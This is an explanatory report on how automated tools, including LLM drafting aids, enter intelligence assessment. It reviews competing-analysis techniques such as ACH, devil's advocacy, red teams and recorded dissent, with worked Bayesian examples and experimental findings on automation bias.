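# Automation bias and competing analysis in intelligence assessment

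## How intelligence assessments are made and where automated tools enter

An intelligence assessment is a written judgement about what is happening in the world or what will happen, based on incomplete and possibly deceptive evidence. Intelligence services write assessments for presidents, ministers, diplomats and military commanders, who have to act on matters they cannot observe for themselves. *AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes decision-makers as delegating their "senses and sense-making" to the service.

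An intelligence service can fail by settling early on one explanation and then interpreting all later evidence in light of it. This report uses "competing analysis" to mean any organised practice that sets a rival explanation or judgement against the leading one. For example, an analyst may have to write down other explanations, a colleague may be assigned to argue the opposite case, or a second agency may record its disagreement. Analysts now do much of their work with automated aids, meaning software that selects, classifies, scores or summarises evidence, or proposes a judgement, while a person makes the decision. Whether competing analysis still works with these aids depends a good deal on which parts of the job the software takes over.

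### From a question to a finished assessment

For example, a country might move armoured brigades towards a neighbour's border, and a minister might ask whether it means to invade. The possible explanations, which analysts call hypotheses, include a routine exercise, a bluff to win concessions, and preparation for war.

The service first has to collect material from satellites, intercepted calls, recruited sources and local newspapers, and someone has to choose where to direct that collection. Tanks near the border fit an invasion, an exercise and a bluff about equally well. Fresh blood supplies in field hospitals fit an invasion far better than an exercise, and analysts call such evidence diagnostic. Competing hypotheses matter even at this stage, because a service that has never considered a bluff will not look for signs of one.

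Analysts next select what to read, because far more material arrives than anyone can get through. The National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019), a research agenda for American intelligence analysis, says that analysts traditionally set up searches, filter the results, and read what looks most relevant. A hypothesis can lose support at this stage without anyone deciding against it, because a report that nobody opens doesn't affect the assessment.

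The analyst then looks for patterns and forms hypotheses. The National Academies note that she may get to only a few of the many questions she could ask about the significance of what she has read. Most named techniques of competing analysis belong to this step. They include analysis of competing hypotheses, which tests each item of evidence against a list of rival hypotheses; devil's advocacy, in which someone is assigned to argue against the leading view; and red teaming, in which a group challenges an assessment, often by reasoning as the adversary would.

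When drafting, the analyst must commit to wording for the key judgements, the short conclusions at the head of the document, and say how confident she is in them. She leaves out much of the rival thinking at this stage. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the alternative hypotheses an analyst entertained and the source biases she weighed "do not travel with the document". A reviewer who wants to reconsider the bluff hypothesis may have to rebuild the case for it from scratch.

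Supervisors and editors review the draft against analytic standards (written rules on such things as sourcing and uncertainty), and the analyst revises or defends it. Other agencies then review it, a step called coordination. One of them may have its own source in the general staff and interpret the brigades quite differently. If discussion does not settle the matter, that agency's sincere dissent can go into the text beside the main judgement. The minister has the last chance to question the judgement, and can ask what else the evidence might mean.

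Analysts return to earlier steps more often than this order suggests, and much of their work happens in conversation. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Pfaff (2026) describes "adjudicating competing interpretations", "surfacing dissent" and building consensus as central to the analyst's job. An automated tool that changes what colleagues argue about can therefore affect competing analysis even if analysts never use it in the formal techniques.

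### Four kinds of automated aid

Nearly everything public about these aids comes from the agencies that use them, in speeches, testimony and web pages. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a November 2026 investigation by the campaign group Privacy International that concentrates on Britain, had to be pieced together from leaked documents, cryptic procurement requests and official statements. The agencies' claims are decent evidence that a tool exists and that they want people to use it, but poor evidence of how well it works.

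Search and triage tools take over the first reading. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has a programme that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages. According to a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, this lets analysts triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction. Ewbank (2024) writes that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) also uses AI for triage, translation and transcription. In the border case, such a tool might rank ten thousand intercepted calls. A call in which two officers complain about fuel for the journey home suggests an exercise, but it is no use to analysts if the tool ranks it too low for them to reach.

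Classification tools label what an image or signal contains. The best-known American one is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over the geospatial part in January 2023. NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that detects, identifies and characterises objects in pictures and video. The agency's deputy director, Markham (2026), told Congress in March that Maven had over 30,000 active users and that military commands had reported detecting objects of interest in up to 80 percent less time in some cases. He also said that automated tools for spotting changes, features and patterns do "about 30 percent of basic analytic work". These figures measure volume and speed. Markham gave no error rate, and he did not define basic analytic work, so it is hard to know what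 the 30 percent is a share of.

Bredenkamp, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the data her agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Analysts will not be able to look at all of it without automated tools.

Scoring and prediction tools attach a number or a warning to a situation. The NGA says that ASPEN, its five-year modernisation programme that began in May 2023, will establish a baseline of an adversary's habits, characterise activity and anticipate events to give earlier warning. Such a baseline contains a hypothesis about what is normal. If an adversary's brigades have gone to the border every September for six years and then gone home, a tool that has learned the pattern may give this September's movement a low score. That score will be right if the movement is another exercise, but disastrously wrong if the adversary held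 the earlier exercises to make observers expect another one.

The fourth kind of tool drafts or reasons using a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and can summarise, draft and answer questions. The CIA's OSIRIS has the longest public record of these tools. Fortune (2024) reported that it wrote annotated summaries and had a chatbot for follow-up questions, and that thousands of analysts across the 18 American intelligence agencies were using it on unclassified material. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought such models were best treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", insightful but unreliable.

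OSIRIS also shows how one kind of automated tool can work on the output of others. Ewbank writes that the open-source material it summarises is itself the product of AI-powered workflows. An analyst who reads one of its paragraphs about the border may be reading a machine's summary of articles that other software chose and translated. A mistake in the selection, translation or summary reaches her in the same fluent prose.

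The record of what analysts ask such systems is itself valuable. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) covered a November breach of an unclassified system that CIA analysts and others use to examine open sources. It did not identify the system as OSIRIS. Security specialists warned that intruders could infer American blind spots from the analysts' searches. Knowing those blind spots would help a government that wants to plant misleading evidence.

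### The CIA's AI "co-workers" and a report without a human author

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "co-workers" for the agency's analysts. They would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", as quoted in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), and would also help with triage and flag trends. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expected it to be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), and expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

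The reassurance is hard to reconcile with the list of tasks. A key judgement is the conclusion of the assessment. An analyst who corrects a machine's draft of one still has to make up her mind, but she starts from the machine's answer and wording. Pfaff goes further and argues that generative AI already affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they see before they reach a conclusion, and that the analyst changes from a sensemaker into an arbiter of what the machine offers. Her note is an argument with no experiment behind it, and the views are her own, but her description fits the drafting of key judgements better than Ellis's does. The check against tradecraft standards, by contrast, might well help competing analysis, for instance by catching a draft that considered no alternative.

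In 2019, the National Academies outlined a similar arrangement as a possible future. The analyst and the system would generate hypotheses together, the analyst would rate them, and the system would search all available data for evidence supporting or contradicting the top-rated ones. The analyst would then choose a working hypothesis, and the system would draft the report. Many human desks don't manage a standing search for conflicting evidence. But this system would run one only for hypotheses the analyst had already rated highly, so it might never test the bluff hypothesis this way.

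Ellis also said that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts of this differ. Semafor wrote that the report involved no human and "may be the first" of its kind anywhere, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called it fully autonomous. Defense One wrote only that AI had generated a report for the first time in the CIA's history. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), a blog post by someone who heard the speech, calls it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, which runs spies. The directorate's reports ordinarily pass on what sources have said and leave the assessment to others, so if the blogger heard correctly, the AI may not have written an assessment. None of the four accounts gives the report's subject or says whether anyone checked it.

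By June 2025 the NGA was already circulating imagery products that no human had worked on, according to its director at the time, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth. The agency labeled them "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether software analyzed the image or only distributed the product. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know this so that they could ask further questions. He added that a human may still need to double-check products used for targeting and warning.

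Officials have kept to the same division of labour since. In May 2026 Bredenkamp promised to make the NGA an "AI first organization" in which software handles volume, speed and pattern recognition and people interpret the results, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). In June the CIA's director, Ratcliffe, spoke of "widespread adoption of AI" and of taking "smart risks", and insisted that "only people can decide which path to follow" (*Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, 2026). By 8 September Ellis was saying that the CIA was already giving its officers advanced models, MeriTalk reported. None of these officials compared analysts' accuracy with and without the tools.

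The early steps have sped up more than the later ones. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief describes an analyst who gets machine-generated correlations in seconds, then waits hours or days for agencies to coordinate, sources to be validated and the work to be approved. Its author sees this wait as friction and wants the surrounding processes redesigned without abandoning rigour. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination concurrently. Some of the waiting is surely waste, but some of it gives other agencies time to read the draft and object, and any faster design has to give them another chance to do so.

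### Relying too much, and too little

Pfaff expects analysts under time pressure or a heavy workload to accept AI-generated content uncritically. Psychologists call the general fault automation bias, which means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose a classifier identifies 90 of 100 vehicles correctly and an analyst working alone identifies 80. If she can't tell the classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones, she does best to accept them all, and her ten errors won't be the result of bias. But if she knows that the classifier is right only half the time about vehicles under camouflage netting, where she does better herself, accepting those labels too is automation bias.

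Relying on an automated aid can lead to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the analyst follows the aid's wrong advice, for example by reporting a missile launcher because the classifier gave that label to a fuel tanker. In an omission error, the analyst misses something because the aid did not point it out. This happens if the triage tool ranks the call about fuel for the journey home so low that nobody reviews it, and so nobody learns that the officers expect to go back. Omissions are harder for a sceptical colleague to catch than a wrong label, which stays on the image, because nothing in the report shows that a call was missed.

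People also err in the other direction, rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgement. This is called algorithm aversion. Suppose a forecasting tool with a better record than the country desk puts the chance of invasion at 70 percent, and an analyst who once saw it miss badly discards the figure and writes "unlikely". At the time, she looks the same as a colleague who overrules a bad forecast for good reasons, so an agency that wants to protect dissent has to protect both of them before it knows whose reasons were good. Telling analysts to trust their tools less would prevent some commission errors but cause some errors of algorithm aversion.

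An automated tool's effect also depends on where it enters the process. A triage tool can filter out the evidence for a bluff before anyone has considered the possibility, while an LLM can produce a draft that covers only one of the three hypotheses. A second agency might catch either mistake, provided it does not use the same software. Search, classification, scoring and drafting tools therefore have to be examined separately to determine which steps of competing analysis each affects.

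## Techniques for competing analysis and how well they work

Most research on competing analysis concerns one technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer devised it at the CIA for analysts working on particularly difficult problems. He published it in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book based on articles he wrote for colleagues between 1978 and 1986. Niemoczynski writes in *Applying Epistemology to Analysis* (2025) that Heuer's work "remains widely influential today". American and British training manuals teach ACH.

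Heuer thought that analysts usually start with the answer that seems most likely, look for evidence that supports it, and stop when they have enough. Much of that evidence would also fit other answers. His chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* sets out eight steps meant to prevent this mistake.

### The eight steps of ACH

In the first step of analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a group of analysts with different backgrounds lists every hypothesis it can think of before anyone judges how likely each one is. Heuer warns against dropping a hypothesis because it is unproven. His main example is deception, since a government that hides its plans well will leave little sign of hiding them. Before India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, American intelligence saw no indication that it was about to do so. Heuer argues that ACH would have put "India is preparing a test and concealing it" on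 the list. He chose this case knowing how it ended, so it illustrates the step but doesn't test whether the step works.

Second, the analysts list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis. They include their own assumptions and ask what they would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. For example, if they would expect an army to call up its reservists before attacking, and it has not done so, they list the missing call-up as evidence against an attack.

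Third, the analysts draw a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side. They take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. Heuer considers this perhaps the most important step, because it shows which items are diagnostic. Fourth, they reword the hypotheses where necessary and remove the items that do not discriminate between them, keeping a separate record of the removed items.

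In the fifth step, the analysts read down the columns and try to reject hypotheses. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is probably the most likely, however much evidence supports the others. Heuer reasons that anyone can compile a long list of facts consistent with almost any reasonable explanation, while a fact that clearly contradicts one is rare and valuable. He calls the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and insists that the analyst, not the matrix, makes the decision.

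In the last three steps, the analysts check how far the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence that might be wrong or planted, report the relative likelihood of all the hypotheses, and name future events that would change their minds.

Later versions of ACH replaced the rough ranking with numerical scores. Analysts score each cell from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent) and add up only the negative scores. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) gives an example in which one hypothesis scores +2 on four items and −2 on a fifth, while another scores 0, 0, +1, 0 and −1. The second wins, with a total of −1 against −2, although only one item supports it, and only weakly. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule misapplies the philosopher Karl Popper's point about falsification. Few single reports could refute "Iran is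 developing a nuclear weapon" the way one black swan refutes "all swans are white".

### The border example in numbers

An analyst can also use Bayes' theorem to combine the same evidence. She starts by giving each hypothesis a prior, its probability before she sees the new evidence. For each hypothesis, she then estimates the likelihood of each item of evidence, the probability of seeing that item if the hypothesis were true. She multiplies each hypothesis's prior by its likelihoods, then divides each result by the total of all the results so that the final probabilities add up to 100 percent.

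This example returns to the brigades at the border and uses invented numbers. The hypotheses are an exercise, an attack, and a coercive signal (the bluff in the earlier example). Exercises are common, so the exercise starts at a probability of 60 percent and the others at 20 percent each.

| Evidence | Likelihood if exercise | Likelihood if attack | Likelihood if bluff | Updated probabilities (exercise / attack / bluff) |
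|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | – | – | 60% / 20% / 20% |
| Troop movement | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 57.1% / 21.4% / 21.4% |
| Field hospitals moved | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 22.9% / 60.0% / 17.1% |
| Exercise announced | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 28.0% / 63.0% / 9.0% |
| Ammunition drawn | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.5% / 85.9% / 4.6% |

The calculation for the exercise is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.00672. The same multiplication gives 0.06048 for the attack and 0.00324 for the bluff. The three products add up to 0.07044, and the attack makes up 85.9 percent of that total.

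The troop movement probably prompted the minister's question, but it hardly changes the assessment. The hospitals change it a great deal, because they are seven times as likely under an attack as under an exercise. The announcement barely helps to distinguish an exercise from an attack, since a government planning an attack might well announce an exercise as cover. It does count against a bluff, which works better if the other side is frightened.

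Suppose the analyst scores the same table by counting minuses, marking an item as inconsistent with a hypothesis whenever its likelihood is below 0.5. The attack gets no minuses, the exercise two and the bluff three. On this evidence, Heuer's rule and Bayes' theorem both rank the attack first.

Unlike the matrix, Bayes' theorem takes the priors into account. Suppose this army exercises at the border so often that the analyst should have started with 97 percent for an exercise, 2 percent for an attack and 1 percent for a bluff. With the same four items of evidence, Bayes' theorem now gives the exercise about 64 percent and the attack 35 percent. The matrix would be identical, and the attack would still have no minuses. The analyst could add the army's history to the matrix as a row, since Heuer allows assumptions to be listed as evidence, but the scoring would not determine how much weight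 it should have.

Counting also discards the strength of the evidence. If all three priors are equal, Bayes' theorem ranks the bluff slightly above the exercise, because hospitals and ammunition are very unlikely in an exercise. Counting minuses puts the exercise ahead, because it has two and the bluff has three. If the analyst gives a double minus to any likelihood of 0.2 or below, the two hypotheses tie. Heuer suggests entering probabilities in the cells when that would help, and the question he has the analyst ask produces a likelihood, but his procedure has no rule for combining the answers.

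Multiplying the likelihoods is only correct if the items are independent once the hypothesis is fixed. But one order for a full dress rehearsal could send out both the hospitals and the ammunition. If the ammunition always went wherever the hospitals went, the fourth item would add no information and the probability of an attack would stay at 63 percent. An ordinary ACH matrix has the same defect because it treats each row separately. *Extending Heuer’s Analysis of Competing Hypotheses Method to Support Complex Decision Analysis* (Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues, 2005) proposes Bayesian networks, which generalise the matrix and can represent dependencies between items.

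Heuer's sixth step, checking how much the conclusion depends on a few pieces of evidence, is useful with either method. If the hospital report came from a single source who turns out to be lying, removing it lowers the estimated probability of an attack from 86 percent to 51 percent. A minister should know this before acting on the 86 percent estimate.

### Experiments on ACH

*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) reports the first experiment to test whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An earlier technical report with the same title (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Twenty-four employees of a research corporation, half of them with experience as intelligence analysts, weighed three explanations for the 1989 gun turret explosion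 on the battleship USS Iowa: a powder charge rammed too hard, a spark from friction, and sabotage by a crew member. They received 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Twelve participants filled in an ACH matrix as they read.

The researchers arranged the evidence so that the friction explanation looked weak at first and strongest at the end. At the end, both groups were still most confident, on average, in the over-rammed charge explanation. They rarely misread what an item meant, reversing its direction only 14 of a possible 984 times, but they gave more weight to items that supported the explanation they already preferred.

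ACH reduced this bias only among people who had never worked as analysts. The correlation between their confidence in an explanation and their rating of the next round's evidence was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among experienced analysts, the correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect among novices is large but weakly supported, because the comparison is between seven people and five, and the significance test treats nine correlations from the same few people as separate observations. The experiment also could not measure accuracy, because nobody has established what caused the explosion.

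An earlier study by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, used problems that had right answers. The Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that he found a significant advantage for ACH over less formal methods. According to Cheikes and colleagues, ACH helped analysts solve one of his two problems but not the other.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), a study of 50 analysts in training at a British intelligence organisation, who had 14 months' experience on average. Half of them, chosen at random, had a half-day of ACH training and then used the technique. The others worked however they liked. The analysts had to say which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, given each tribe's share of the population and 12 facts about him, such as his age and languages. The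 right answer, calculated with Bayes' theorem, was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46 percent.

Nine of the 25 analysts using ACH (36 percent) chose Conda, as did eight of the 24 others who gave an answer (33 percent). Guessing would have produced 25 percent.

The analysts using ACH did some things better. Twenty of them considered which items were diagnostic, against eight of those working without it, and 15 tested how sensitive their conclusion was, against one. But only three used the tribes' population shares, against 13 in the other group. The shares mattered on this task because treating the tribes as equally common makes the Acanda narrowly more likely than the Conda on the 12 facts, although the Acanda make up only 5 percent of the population.

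A defender of ACH could fairly say that the task exposed its weakest point and that hardly anyone used it as designed, since only five of the 25 relied solely on inconsistent evidence and most added up the evidence on both sides. The result is therefore more informative about what happens when an organisation teaches ACH, which is what an agency needs to know, than about what a perfect user would achieve. The researchers expect ACH to do no better on real problems, where the evidence is less clear. That is plausible, but their task also supplied every hypothesis in advance, so ACH could not help analysts think of one they had missed.

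Mandel and colleagues analysed the same 50 analysts' probability estimates, so their paper isn't a second, independent test. Each analyst's four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the ACH group and 154 percent in the other group. The average error was 0.26 with ACH and 0.21 without it, compared with 0.33 for random numbers. Mandel and colleagues write that the analysts who didn't use ACH performed better, but the difference in error was not statistically significant (p = 0.14) and, with so few people, could easily be chance. It is clearer that ACH users rated the usefulness of the 12 facts much more accurately, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.17, but didn't use this knowledge to make better estimates.

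The same paper tested two ways of correcting analysts' estimates after they were made. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent reduced the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted figures across all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61 percent, and groups of three gave most of the benefit of averaging. Averaging random numbers reduced their error about as much, so part of the improvement did not depend on what the analysts knew. However, averaging also improved the ranking of the four tribes only when the estimates were real, so the analysts collectively had knowledge that most of their individual estimates did not show.

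In a 2019 experiment, Whitesmith used a more realistic intelligence scenario and found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. She notes that many studies in this field have fewer than 50 participants, and that a small sample does not by itself make a study too weak to detect an effect. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants seem not to have applied ACH properly. Neither group showed the expected bias, so ACH had no bias to correct.

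In a few small experiments, ACH has repeatedly failed to improve the judgement of experienced or trained analysts. It does seem to make people look harder at the quality of individual pieces of evidence. That effect would be worth keeping, whether a person or an LLM fills in the matrix.

### Assigned and sincere opponents

Devil's advocacy works on the group instead of the individual, and it has a somewhat better experimental record. Charles Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), combined the results of many laboratory experiments. People who heard a devil's advocate criticise an expert's recommendation made better decisions than people who heard only the recommendation. Dialectical inquiry, in which someone presents a complete counter-plan based on opposite assumptions, showed no reliable advantage over the expert's recommendation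 alone. The experiments support the idea that criticism helps, but most concerned business decisions. An analyst judging a foreign general staff may have to deal with deliberate deception, which a company planning a new product usually does not face.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared people who sincerely disagreed with their group to people assigned to argue the opposing case. They tested three versions of the assigned advocate. In one, the group knew that the advocate privately held the view she was defending, in another it knew that she did not, and in the third it didn't know what she believed. The sincere dissenter stimulated more and better solutions than any of the assigned advocates.

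In the first of those versions, the advocate believed what she was saying and the group knew it, yet the assignment alone seems to have weakened her effect. This is probably because colleagues can attribute her persistence to the role, whereas they wonder what a person has seen if she keeps disagreeing even when it hurts her. In a companion experiment, Nemeth's team also found signs that an assigned advocate led people to think of further support for their original view. If so, they would feel that they had examined the alternative while becoming more attached to that view.

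These experiments measured the thoughts and solutions that people produced, so they do not show that sincere dissent makes intelligence assessments more accurate. They are still relevant to whether assigned dissent can replace sincere dissent, because an agency can order someone to argue the other side but not to believe it. Israeli military intelligence has had a standing unit to argue the other side since the surprise attack of 1973.

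### Red teams and the Team B exercise

In the border example, a red team playing the neighbour's general staff might say that it would announce an exercise to cover an attack, or that it always takes its field hospitals on manoeuvres. Either remark would help an analyst estimate how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis, but not how probable an attack is.

The most famous American case is Team B. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the director of central intelligence, let panels of outsiders review the same evidence on Soviet strategic forces that government analysts were using for their annual estimate. Conservative critics had complained for years that the analysts were too complacent, and the analysts had underestimated the growth of the Soviet missile force in the 1960s. Two of the panels studied the technical questions of air defence and missile accuracy. The third, under the Harvard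 historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives. Its members wrote in their report that they were known for taking a "more somber view" of the threat than the official consensus.

The Team B panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and that official analysts had assumed too readily that Soviet leaders thought like Americans. Red teams exist to challenge assumptions like that one. But several of the panel's specific claims were inaccurate. Anne Hessing Cahn notes in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993) that the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, when it had 235.

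The panel's reasoning about submarines was worse. It found no evidence that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting American submarines without using sound, and suggested that the absence of evidence might mean such a system was already in secret use. Failing to see a programme can't make it more likely, though Heuer is right that it may still exist. Suppose an analyst gives the secret system a 5 percent chance of existing, and thinks she would see no evidence 90 percent of the time if it existed and always if it did not. After seeing none, she should lower the chance to about 4.5 percent. If the system were very well concealed, the chance would stay just under 5 percent.

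The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 1978 that the objectives panel had represented only one segment of opinion. A team chosen because its members already leaned one way can still find real faults in an assessment, but agreement among its members is weak evidence that they are right. Newspapers had reported on the exercise by the end of 1976, and people arguing over arms control used it against their opponents. How much the exercise changed that year's estimate is still disputed.

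There is very little evidence that red teams improve accuracy in general. Micah Zenko's *Red Team* (2015), probably the best-known book on the subject, relies on case histories, and some cases support red teams while others don't. Before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden, officials had a red team review the intelligence on the house in Abbottabad. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2015), report that estimates of the probability that he was there ranged from roughly 40 to 95 percent, with the red team's towards the lower end. Bin Laden was there, but it is hard to learn from such cases because one outcome can't show that the lower estimates were unreasonable. To find out whether red teams help, an agency would have to record probabilities before and after many reviews and compare them with what happened.

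### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

The best-known dissent in an American intelligence assessment is in the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, which the agencies produced in under three weeks, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research wrote that the evidence did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq was making an integrated effort to acquire nuclear weapons. Because the bureau did not see such an effort under way, it declined to predict when Iraq might have a bomb.

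Much of the argument concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The majority thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The bureau accepted the view of Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more probably meant for artillery rockets. In Heuer's terms, the two sides disagreed about whether the tubes were diagnostic, and a reader could have asked the experts about that. The Energy Department still joined the majority in thinking that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, so agreement about the tubes did not settle the main judgement.

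After the invasion, inspectors found no revived nuclear programme, so the dissent had been right. It had given policymakers a written explanation, before the war, of why a competent agency was unconvinced. It also made it harder to claim later that all the agencies had agreed.

But a recorded dissent cannot inform readers who receive the judgement without it. The public version of the estimate, released the same month, said that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but did not name the agencies or explain their reasons. The bureau had also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", in an annex near the back of the classified document. President Bush repeated the claim in his State of the Union address in January 2003, crediting it to the British government. In July, a White House official said that neither Bush nor his national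 security adviser had read as far as the annex.

One vindicated dissent also does not show that dissenters are usually right. The same bureau joined the other agencies in wrongly judging that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the estimate contained no formal dissent on that question. To know how much weight the bureau's disagreements deserve, one would need its whole record, including the times it dissented and the majority was right.

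### Whether losing a weak technique matters

Teaching ACH takes time, and in Mandel and Dhami's data it seems to have drawn analysts' attention away from the base rates. These are reasonable objections to the view that there is "nothing to lose" by teaching ACH, which the two researchers often heard during several years of work with intelligence trainers.

One could argue from the same data that if ACH doesn't make analysts more accurate, an agency loses nothing when its automated tools lead them to skip it. This is probably correct for ACH's scoring rule, and an agency that replaced that rule with Bayesian arithmetic might well do better.

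The argument fails for the rest of the procedure, because the experiments on accuracy did not test what those steps are meant to do. They could not show whether a group session produces the bluff hypothesis when a single analyst would have overlooked it. They also scored the person filling in the matrix, while the National Academies note that structured techniques are also meant to improve teamwork and document the reasoning. For example, a second agency reading the border matrix might know that this army usually brings its hospitals on exercises. It can change one likelihood from 0.1 to 0.4, which lowers the probability of an attack from 86 to 67 percent. With only the finished text, it would have to guess where the disagreement lay. How often reviewers use a matrix this way is unknown.

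There is a little evidence on what makes such exchanges useful. Dhami and colleagues describe an experiment by Gregorio Convertino and others in which nine groups of three students used a shared version of ACH. Every group showed confirmation bias, but it was stronger in groups whose members had started with similar beliefs. The experiment was small and had no comparison without ACH, so this is weak evidence. It fits the findings on sincere dissent, and suggests that who takes part may matter more than the ACH matrix they use.

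Better data on averaging support the same view. Mandel and colleagues also cite Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner's study of a classified prediction market, where American analysts entered their own forecasts and could see the combined figure. Those forecasts were substantially more accurate than forecasts on the same questions produced in the usual way. Such gains require several people who know different things or make different mistakes, so an agency can lose the gains even if every analyst fills in the matrix correctly.

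## Why people defer to automated advice

Most of the evidence on automation bias comes from cockpits and hospitals, where researchers can build a task with a known right answer, plant an error in the aid's advice, and count how many people follow the wrong advice. The error rates they find would probably be different for a desk officer judging whether a neighbouring country means to invade, but the reasons people defer are more likely to apply.

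### The simulated-flight experiment

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people doing the same simulated flight task with and without an automated aid. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail.

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights alone at a computer, each lasting a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into its red zone, which happened 100 times in all. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

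The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of these on average, while students without it missed 3 percent. These misses were omission errors. On another six events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed it 65 percent of the time, although the gauge or map on the same screen contradicted it. Nearly a quarter of them made all six of these commission errors.

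In the 1999 paper, the students with the aid gave more correct responses over all 100 events than the students without it (88.7 against 83.7), because they got 83.0 of the 88 ordinary events right and the unaided students got only 71.9. The abstract says that the unaided students outperformed the others, but that is true only of the events on which the aid failed.

Those averages also show that the aid's value depends heavily on its failure rate. For every 100 events the aid handled correctly, the students gave about 13 more correct responses than they would have without it. For every 100 it got wrong, they would have given about 52 fewer. If they had behaved the same way with a worse aid, they would have done better without it once it failed on more than about 20 percent of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important, which an intelligence service could not do. Missing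 one preparation for war matters more than correctly labelling a great many lorries, so weighting events by importance would push the tolerable failure rate far below 20 percent.

### Attention and authority

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reported several explanations from Skitka and her colleagues. People choose whatever takes the least effort, they work less hard when they share a task, and they treat computers as authorities that know more than they do. The first two explanations imply that people with an aid stop looking at the raw evidence. If the third is right, they may look at it and still believe the computer. In competing analysis, showing an analyst the contrary evidence should therefore help if she has stopped looking, but won't do much if she has already seen it and trusts the computer more than herself.

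Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed the attention explanation in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). When an aid handles one of a person's tasks, she shifts her attention to the others. Usually nothing goes wrong, so she concludes that she can safely check the raw evidence even less. If she notices a failure, she pays attention again, but a failure she misses reinforces the habit. Parasuraman and Manzey found the same pattern in experts and novices. They also thought that a person's attention could lapse even while she looked at the right display, so that she failed to take in information that contradicted the aid.

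The flight experiment gives this account some support. The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. They still missed two in five of the events it left out.

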